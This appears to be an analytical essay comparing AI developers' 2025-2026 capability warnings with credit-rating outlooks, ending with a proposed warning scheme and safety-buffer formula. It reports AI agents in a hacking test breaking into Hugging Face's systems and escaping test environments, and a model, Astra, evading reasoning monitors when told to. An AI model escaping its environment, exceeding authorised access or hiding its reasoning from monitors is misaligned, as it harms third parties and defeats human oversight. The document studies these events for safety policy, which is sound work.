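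State regulators had already stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital for mortgage-backed securities. In 2009, as the agencies downgraded huge numbers of these securities, the regulators switched to estimates of the losses to come. Insurers could then keep downgraded securities that they would previously have had a strong reason to sell, but the change also removed much of the capital meant to absorb losses on the riskiest ones. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* treats the change as an elimination of capital requirements, and insurers' behaviour fits that description. Outside mortgage-backed securities, they kept the speculative-grade share of their portfolios at almost exactly 5% from 2005 to 2015, partly by selling what the agencies had downgraded. By 2015, mortgage-backed securities made up 40% of all their speculative-grade holdings.

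## How warnings about AI models have been given and received since 2025

Only a handful of warnings about AI models have been recorded, all since early 2025, whereas researchers who study credit warnings have decades of records. In each case, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google gave notice that a model was near a capability threshold, might have crossed it, or had a dangerous new ability. Lead time is harder to measure for these warnings than for warnings of a credit downgrade, which has a known date, because a company that "cannot rule out" a crossing may never learn whether or when it happened. Often, researchers can measure only the time between the notice and the model's release.

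### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards, 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its second-level safeguards. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, reported "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", Anthropic's name for the third level. Staff had tested six versions of the model and found improved performance in every area of danger. The model had also given people some help in trials that used harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Of the notices issued in this period, this one most closely resembles a rating agency's outlook, because it gave a direction, a rough likelihood and the model concerned, and because Anthropic issued it while still confident that the current model was below the threshold.

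Anthropic sped up its work on monitoring and on classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. After the launch, it decided to apply the new safeguards to its next top model even if the model turned out not to need them, partly to be ready and partly to find their faults early. That model, Claude Opus 4, was released in May. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the third level of protection. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it at the second level.

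The new classifiers blocked a narrow range of help, at first only with biological weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls that the company introduced to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

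Outside reaction was modest. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a blog post about the February release, noted the warning and concluded that things looked good for now but "we are rapidly approaching the danger zone". In May, TIME published an article about the safeguards early and then temporarily removed it, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post critical of the company.

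Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Its later references to a "zone of ambiguity" show that it never got a clear answer in biology. Anthropic activated the safeguards about three months after the warning, which was enough time because it had been preparing them since 2023. A company starting from nothing in February would probably not have finished by May.

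### OpenAI's notice on biology, 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold, but it gave no date. In an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more specifically that the company expected some successors of o3, one of its reasoning models, to reach that threshold.

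The announcement contained no test scores, so readers had to take the forecast largely on trust. OpenAI described evaluations it ran during training and admitted that its assessments rested on assumptions about weapon-making that are hard to test.

OpenAI had already begun much of the preparation. It had put early versions of its safeguards on o3, which was still below the threshold, and had used the experience to fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations. It was pairing biologists with people skilled at breaking through safeguards, because few people have both skills. It also planned a July meeting on biological defence for government researchers and nonprofits. Heidecke told Axios that the systems for catching misuse would need "near perfection", because even one failure in 100,000 would be too many.

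OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High, on 17 July, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. The model could browse the web and carry out long tasks. In its system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks but better at combining many sources. On ten questions chosen because they required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Other experts found that the agent made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

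OpenAI acted anyway because its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and a series of gains that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with each model, but it makes the date of the crossing arbitrary, since no single gain was decisive. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gave the company's next major model the same status, with the same admission about the evidence.

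Reviewers mostly approved. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that OpenAI's safeguards were now "load-bearing", because the company's claim that the model was safe no longer depended on the model's lack of ability. IBTimes UK's headline left out the uncertainty, much as one news agency later called Meta's negative outlook a downgrade.

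The launch came 29 days after the notice, in the same month as the planned meeting on biological defence. OpenAI had been preparing for much longer, but anyone outside the company who began work because of the notice had four weeks to prepare before the launch.

### Google's alerts, 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a model card, which an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune called meagre and worrying.

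Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gave the alert in a sentence in a technical section. The card reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that models might reach the Critical level "in the foreseeable future". The version released in March had solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

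A second alert followed on 1 August, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model knew enough about some weapons scenarios to reach the early alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the Critical level, but released it with extra safeguards and an internal safety case for them. An alert threshold is meant to give time before the next model, but Google reported the alert and its doubt about the Critical level at the same time, for the same model.

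By November, further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the Critical level, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The newer and generally stronger Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for these weapons. But Google had revised its framework in September. The old Critical level described a model that could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. The new one depends on how much severe harm Google expects in the real world. Google called the new version better calibrated, and it may be, but outsiders can't tell how much of the change in status came from the revision. Google has no equivalent of the separate status that Fitch uses for ratings affected by a change of method.

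The cyber alert stayed in force after the revision. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old test, which left almost no room to measure further progress. It completed none of a newer set of 13 from start to finish, and Google judged it to be above the alert threshold but below the Critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes a passage in which Google gave the same verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The alert therefore stood for at least six months without a model reportedly reaching the Critical level. Because the alert gave no date for that, it can't be judged right or wrong. Keeping it in force required some extra testing and safeguards from Google, and outsiders had paid more attention to the late paperwork than to the alert.

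### Anthropic's doubts about automated research, 2026

Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had crossed its lower threshold for automated research. When it reported this uncertainty about Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it also published a sabotage risk report, which examined the danger that the model might covertly undermine the people relying on it. Readers of such a report can examine the company's argument about the risk even if nobody can determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

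It is hard to judge whether later events confirmed the doubt expressed in February. Anthropic determined nine months later, in November, that it had met its threshold, but it had replaced the threshold in between, and the determination was partly a forecast.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the bank chiefs, April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model could already find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser if a user asked it to. According to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning, and Anthropic counted thousands of serious flaws, of which less than 1% had been repaired. With so few repaired, the claim was alarming but also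 hard to check, since publishing the details would have helped attackers.

The company held back the public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 organisations that build or run critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It promised a public report within 90 days.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met at the Treasury with the heads of some of the largest American banks. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those called, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. The officials wanted to make sure that the banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. The meeting was arranged at short notice, but many of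 the executives were already in Washington for an industry event, so it was less disruptive than the headlines suggested.

The timing also makes it unlikely that officials were reacting to public alarm. Anthropic had briefed the government before the announcement, and Sullivan & Cromwell had no doubt that the meeting resulted from those talks. The private notice seems to have prompted the official response, and press reports of the meeting then added to the public reaction.

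Three days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of "a sense of urgency" on Fox News. He said Anthropic had agreed to delay the release until officials had "figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met major banks and financial firms that day, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026) reported that the White House was encouraging banks to use Mythos to check their own systems. The chief executive of Barclays called on banks to understand and fix the weaknesses quickly. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was skilled at "scaring people" when it launched products.

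The officials in these accounts called meetings and gave advice, and none is reported to have ordered a shutdown or seized the model. Share prices are much weaker evidence of how people reacted to the news. Bank and software shares move for many reasons in any week, and investors learned of the model and the emergency meeting within days of each other. A fall in prices could therefore be a response to the model, the meeting, or something else.

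The announcement gave no advance warning of Mythos itself, but it did give some notice of similar models from other companies. Financial industry sources were already telling the BBC that another American developer might soon release one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI issued its own notice exactly four months later.

### OpenAI's notice on Astra, August 2026

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI still placed its best released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, clearly below its top cyber threshold. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the GPT-5.6 models High. In tests, Sol could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target without help. The card suggested that the advantage this left to defenders might shrink as models improved.

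Four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days, and it published no scores. The company isolated its test environments more strictly, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules, and planned for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

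Staff who receive a top-priority alert from the monitoring system have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

OpenAI also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, but not only because of the notice. Earlier in the summer, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the two-week pause from that incident. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, while it raised its safety and security standards. The incident and the doubts about Astra both contributed to these delays, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The warning led most directly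 to the pause announced on 7 August, on work that fell short of the new rules.

The Hugging Face break-in also poses a problem for warning systems based on thresholds, because Astra, the model that the warning was about, was not involved and had harmed nobody. Fortune (2026) reported that the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical, and it says that its normal safeguards, which were off for the test, would have prevented the attack. Even so, the test caused real damage, and no one had warned about Sol.

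Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to slow down because of what its own model could do. She also noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and asked whether the company had caught the danger in time. The praise she quoted, for "erring on the side of caution", came from an OpenAI researcher.

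On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

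OpenAI released Astra two days later. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It reported that when testers tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for Sol. However, monitoring the model's reasoning had become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the monitors read. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

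The restrictions had a drawback for the people the warning was meant to help. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate work on fixing weaknesses, and that false flags might interrupt tasks unrelated to security, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026).

Officials seem to have reacted more calmly than in April. *Preparing for Impact* (2026) was one public response, in which Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, advised organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. It appeared on 4 September, the day after the release, so organisations that relied on it got none of the four weeks' notice that OpenAI had given.

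OpenAI's warning in August might have caused less alarm than Anthropic's in April however OpenAI had delivered it, because the danger was already familiar. Banks and regulators had held their meetings, and the owners of critical software had spent months looking for flaws with Mythos. Anthropic had also described thousands of unrepaired flaws in software that everyone uses, while OpenAI's first notice described none. It is therefore hard to tell how much OpenAI's staged approach contributed to the calm. OpenAI named a published threshold, admitted its doubt and followed up within a month, whereas Anthropic revealed a startling ability all at once.

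### How much time the warnings gave

| Warning | First notice | What followed | Interval | Crossing confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | February 2025 | Safeguards activated for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About three months | No |
| Google, cyberattacks | By 9 May 2025 | Alert still in force in November 2025 | At least six months | No |
| OpenAI, biology | 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as High, 17 July 2025 | 29 days | No |
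| Google, biological and similar weapons | 1 August 2025 | Critical level ruled out by November 2025 | Three to four months | No |
| Anthropic, automated research | February 2026 | Threshold met, November 2026 | Nine months | Yes, partly on a forecast and under a new threshold |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | The ability already existed | None | Not framed as a threshold warning |
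| OpenAI, Astra | 7 August 2026 | Confirmed 1 September, released 3 September | 25 days to confirmation, 27 to release | Yes |

The 25-day interval for Astra, the most precise in the table, measures how long OpenAI took to become sure of what the model could do. Astra already existed when the testing began, and it could probably do on 7 August most of what OpenAI confirmed on 1 September. The public had warning before the release, but not before the ability existed inside the company, where the weights could already be stolen or the model could already misbehave. By contrast, the notices of February and June 2025 and Google's cyber alert were forecasts about later models. Anthropic and OpenAI then applied stronger safeguards without establishing that Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had crossed a threshold, and Google had reported no crossing by November 2025.

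Early notice most clearly helped the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried out their biological safeguards before they were sure they needed them, and both found faults they could fix without an emergency. It is harder to show that outsiders used the time well. The best-documented preparation outside a developer is Project Glasswing, which depended on Anthropic giving defenders the model along with the warning.

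Readers can't tell from seven warnings by three companies which style of notice works best, because the warnings also differ in the type of danger, the strength of the evidence, how much officials already knew and whether the public could use the model. Any of these differences could explain why one warning led to emergency meetings and another led to a sentence in a model card. The table also includes only warnings that companies chose to publish, so it would omit any case in which a developer kept quiet about a model approaching a threshold or failed to notice.

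## Choosing the warning levels and where each begins

The companies that have warned about AI models since 2025 have used phrases such as "a substantial probability", "may meet" and "in the foreseeable future". Readers can't easily compare these phrases, and nobody can check afterwards whether they were right. A small set of fixed levels, each with a stated probability and period, would fix much of this. Credit rating agencies' outlooks and watches are the obvious pattern to copy, but AI models differ from borrowers in ways that affect the design.

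### What carries over from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies keep warnings separate from grades, and when they put a grade on watch for a possible change, they usually say roughly when the review will end. Both practices would suit AI warnings, because whoever issues a warning could report a doubt about a model without declaring that the model has crossed a threshold, and readers would know roughly when to expect an answer.

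The agencies also need both positive and negative outlooks, because a borrower's finances can improve or get worse. An AI developer's best model is rarely less capable than the one before, though the developer may also sell smaller, weaker models. An AI outlook therefore needs to cover only increases in capability, and most of the uncertainty is about timing.

Credit warnings last too long to copy directly for AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists the release dates of the models tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 in May 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in August 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. If a generation lasts three to six months, a two-year outlook like S&P's would span at least four generations,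 and a 90-day watch might end only when the model's successor was ready.

AI warnings also have little history to learn from. Moody's has decades of records, but only two of the seven AI warnings since 2025 ended in a confirmed threshold crossing, and one of those was confirmed partly on the basis of a forecast. For some years, any probability attached to an AI warning level will have to come from forecasts and expert judgement.

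Credit warnings differ from AI warnings most in what the recipient can do in response. A borrower on watch can repair its finances and keep its rating. An AI company can delay training a more capable model, but once a model has a dangerous ability, the company can only prepare for it, because training the model to refuse requests hides the ability without removing it.

In one respect, it is easier to judge whether a warning about an AI model was accurate than whether a warning about a borrower was. If a borrower responds to a warning by repairing its finances, the warning looks the same in hindsight as a false alarm. An AI developer that uses the warning to prepare will still cross the capability threshold, so if the crossing doesn't come, the forecast was probably wrong, unless the developer slowed its training.

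### Three levels

The scheme below is an illustration. Its numbers are starting points for discussion, and a real issuer would probably choose different numbers for different dangers.

| Level | Claim | Evidence required | Probability and horizon | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | The developer will probably have a model over the threshold within a year | A model has passed the alert threshold, and a written forecast gives its method and assumptions | At least 50% within 12 months | A model goes on watch or reaches the threshold, or two assessments in a row put the chance below 30%. After 12 months, the issuer renews it with a new forecast or lets it lapse |
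| Watch | This model may already be over the threshold | Tests of the hardest steps no longer rule it out | At least 5% now | The issuer decides within 45 days, with one extension. It clears the model only if new evidence puts the chance below 2% |
| Reached | This model is over the threshold | A realistic simulation of the threat, or several independent kinds of evidence that agree | At least 80% now | The issuer shows that the evidence was wrong |

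An outlook concerns a developer's future models, while a watch concerns an existing model. Each danger needs its own warning level. For example, a developer whose model has reached OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity could also have an outlook for Critical.

The evidence takes more work to gather at each level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common types of assessment. The least demanding compares a new model with earlier ones on benchmarks. Another tests for specific skills that experts believe an attacker must have to cause serious harm, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding simulates much of an attack, for instance in an uplift study. The Forum suggests using the more demanding types when the simpler ones are inconclusive, though it notes that real assessments are often less orderly.

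Assessors could issue an outlook based on benchmark comparisons and a forecast. A watch would begin when tests of the difficult skills no longer showed that the model lacked anything important. Assessors would normally need a simulation to declare that a model had reached the threshold. Automated AI research is harder to simulate, so assessors would depend more on records of how much work the models do inside the company.

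A watch begins at a low probability because a needless review usually costs much less than a missed crossing. Suppose a review costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million in damage if the model is over the threshold. The review is worth doing whenever the chance of that exceeds 5%. Many watches will therefore end with the issuer clearing the model, and readers need to know this in advance. S&P's CreditWatch requires a much higher probability, at least one in two.

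An outlook means people should spend months preparing, so it needs a higher probability. An issuer could use S&P's figure of one in three. That would give more notice, but more outlooks would lapse. A figure of 50% would better match what most people mean by "likely".

The deadline for a watch has to fit within a model generation. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra was over its Critical threshold, so 45 days is feasible at least for cyberattacks. It may not be feasible in biology, where Anthropic's laboratory trial was inconclusive. If the extension also runs out, the issuer could move the model to "reached, unconfirmed". The developer would then treat the model as over the threshold, but outsiders could see that this was because it lacked evidence of safety, not because the model had been proven dangerous.

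### Why entry and exit points should differ

Suppose an issuer puts a developer on alert whenever its best model scores 40 or more on a 100-point test, and ends the alert whenever the score drops below 40. The test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four points. If the model's true score is 40, each result is equally likely to fall above or below 40, and four tests have a seven in eight chance of producing results on both sides. The alert would turn on and off even though the model's ability had not changed, and people would soon stop paying attention to it.

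If the alert instead begins at 40 and ends below 32, only about 2% of tests of the same model would end it. Requiring two low scores in a row makes it even less likely that the alert ends by mistake. Thermostats work in a similar way, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

In the illustrative scheme, an outlook begins at a probability of 50% and ends below 30%, and a watch begins at 5% and ends below 2%. One assessment is enough to begin an outlook, but ending it takes two, because missing a threshold crossing is usually worse than preparing for a few extra months. Unlike rating agencies, which are slow to change a grade in either direction, the scheme is slow only to end a warning.

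A warning level should also be based on the developer's most capable model rather than its latest release. Otherwise, launching a small, cheap model could end an outlook while a more dangerous model was still in use. If a level changes because the issuer has adopted a new test or rewritten the threshold, the issuer should label it a change of method, as Fitch does with ratings under criteria observation.

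Because of the gap, an outlook based on a misleading early test will last longer than it should, and people will keep paying for preparations they don't need. A 12-month limit on each outlook contains this cost, because the issuer has to make a new forecast to renew it.

### How large the safety buffer has to be

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the sixfold margin that Anthropic later dropped were both meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous capability threshold before the next round of tests. A buffer also has to allow for the time needed to prepare safeguards and for tests that underestimate a model.

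Consider the worst case. A model scores just below the alert threshold, so nobody reacts. Some time passes before the next test, which sets off the alert. Staff then need more time to get the safeguards ready, and the developer's models keep improving throughout. The first model may also have been more capable than its score suggested, either because the testers failed to draw out everything it could do or because the result happened to be low. Adding these up gives the buffer:

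*Safety buffer = rate of progress × (time between tests + time to prepare safeguards) + allowance for abilities the tests fail to draw out + allowance for measurement error*

Suppose the capability threshold is 80 on the 100-point test. Models gain four points a month, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguards take four months to prepare. The allowance for hidden abilities is five points. The allowance for error is 6.6 points, which covers 95% of cases if the standard deviation is four points. The buffer is 4 × (3 + 4) + 5 + 6.6 = 39.6 points, so the alert threshold is 80 − 39.6, or about 40.

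We can check this with a model that scores 40, whose true level could be almost 52. By the next test, three months later, the developer's best model could be at 64. After four more months, spent preparing safeguards, it could be at 80, just as the safeguards are ready.

The same figures show where a watch should begin. A watch concerns what a model can do now, so the issuer leaves out future progress and subtracts only the two allowances. That gives 80 − 5 − 6.6, or about 68. If progress is steady, a developer that passes 40 in one test will have a model on watch about seven months later.

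If progress doubles to eight points a month, the buffer grows to 67.6 points and the alert threshold falls to about 12. A developer starting from zero takes 20 months to reach 80 at four points a month, and spends half of that time under alert. At eight points a month, the developer gets there in ten months and spends about 85% of that time under alert. A model that scores 12 fails at almost everything in the test, so outsiders learn little more from an alert at that level than that the company is building advanced models.

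The developer can recover a useful alert by shortening the delays:

| Progress (points a month) | Months between tests | Months to prepare | Safety buffer | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 67.6 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 51.6 | 28.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 43.6 | 36.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 27.6 | 52.4 |

If scores rise eight points a month, each month the developer saves on testing or preparation allows the alert threshold to be eight points higher. The issuer can then wait until a model has shown more of the dangerous ability. This makes faster preparation more useful than an earlier alarm, which gains time by going off on weaker evidence and so produces more false alarms. Faster preparation also helps if the warning comes late or never comes.

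Some safeguards take so long to prepare that no alert could come early enough, so a developer has to start work on them before any test result gives it a reason to. If preparation took twenty months, as it did for Anthropic's third-level safeguards, and models gained four points a month, the buffer would be about 104 points, which is more than the whole scale.

### Abilities that the tests fail to draw out

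The five-point allowance for hidden abilities was a made-up figure, and real gaps vary widely. Part of the gap comes from how much computing power testers let a model use on a problem. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They let the models submit many answers and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to five million added about 12 points on average. On FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems, raising it from one million tokens to ten million also added about 12 points, but the researchers used only 12 problems and the gains differed greatly between models. On a test of medical conversations and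 one of software repairs, larger budgets added less than half a point.

If the allowance in the worked example were 12 points instead of five, the alert threshold would drop from 40 to about 33. A developer with a test like the medical one would need almost no allowance for the budget, but would still need some for other weaknesses in the set-up, because the researchers chose simple methods and did not try to get the best performance from each model.

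In several of the tests, newer models gained more from large budgets than older models did, solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. A developer that always tests with the same small budget will therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last. It will also underestimate the rate of progress, and both errors will make the buffer too small.

Cyber tests show no clear end to these gains. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that progress rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. In the later work by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models were still improving on a set of shorter hacking tasks at 50 million tokens.

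When scores rise steadily with the token budget, a developer can use its own tests to estimate how much to allow for attackers who spend more. Suppose a model scores 30 with one million tokens and 36 with ten million. If the pattern continues, it would score about 42 with 100 million. A developer that tests at ten million but expects serious attackers to spend ten times as much should allow at least six points. AISI notes that setting the budget too high wastes money, so testers have to find the point at which extra tokens stop improving results much.

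A model's score also depends on its tools and instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which found that models that fail without tools often succeed with a better set-up. The study concludes that a claim about ability that omits the set-up "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". An outlook should therefore state the budget, the tools and the number of attempts behind the score.

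### When progress is not a straight line

The buffer formula assumes that scores rise by the same amount every month. They may not, even if ability grows steadily, because a test can become saturated. Once models can do nearly everything in the test, their scores stop rising, and a developer that relies on those scores will think progress has slowed.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a recent example. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, in hours of an expert's time, that the model can complete with 80% reliability. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, although AISI limited both models to a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often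 that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore keeps the limit, which it knows understates their ability, so that it can compare models over time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The two newer models then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024.

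If the length of tasks a model can complete doubles at a steady rate, a developer can still use the formula by counting in doublings instead of points. Suppose a threshold corresponds to tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the developer again needs seven months for testing and preparation. Leaving out the two allowances, the alert falls at tasks of about 4.4 hours if the doubling time is eight months, and about 2.8 hours if it is 4.7 months. For a model that can manage one-hour tasks, the shorter doubling time cuts the expected time to the threshold from 24 months to 14. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 in the space of three months.

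Jumps in capability are harder to handle. If one model scores 38 and the next scores 70, the developer goes from no alert to a watch without first issuing an outlook. AISI saw a smaller jump between two versions of Mythos Preview, when the later one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had finished before. Developers can reduce the danger by testing during training, so that a jump between releases shows up as several smaller steps.

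A developer could also base the buffer on a fast rate of progress instead of the average one, but it is hard to know which jumps will last. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos, suggests that the model's lead may have come partly from an unusually large amount of training compute for Anthropic. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. A buffer based on the jump would then be too large and would set off the alert too early.

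### How well people forecast AI capabilities

An outlook needs a forecast as well as a score, and such forecasts have a mixed record. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed about the year ahead, most of them early in their careers or from outside the field. Their median forecasts were accurate for several benchmarks. They expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 40%, and it was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

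Forecasters in the survey also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which is much closer to the forecast an outlook requires. The median forecaster put the chance of the cybersecurity rating rising from low to medium at 60%, and it did rise. For biological and similar weapons, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was only 30%, and that happened too. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help.

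One missed forecast at 30% says little about the forecasters' skill, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. The case also shows why thresholds are harder to forecast than scores. OpenAI applied the High rating without definitive evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, so the forecasters had to predict the company's caution as well as the model's ability. An outlook would be easier to judge if the issuer said in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

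Over a longer period, most people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

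Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75%. At 75%, something they expected in 12 months would take 16, so an outlook based on their scenario would have lapsed four months too early.

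An issuer that relies on company leaders may therefore see more of its outlooks lapse, while one that relies on outside generalists may be surprised by more crossings. An issuer could ask both groups, publish the range of their forecasts and record which group does better. AI systems now make it cheaper to collect forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. He also notes that nobody yet knows how well they do on less ordinary questions, and questions about a disputed capability threshold may fall into that group.

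A trend line based on a single benchmark ends once models saturate that benchmark. To avoid this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper extends the trend three years ahead but notes that progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems help with research.

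Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a single straight line still fits AI progress by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. The worked example's doubling in the pace of progress is therefore consistent with recent experience.

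The three measures that showed acceleration mostly covered mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A developer should therefore be careful about using a rate from coding tests to set a buffer for biological weapons, where much of the difficulty is in laboratory work.

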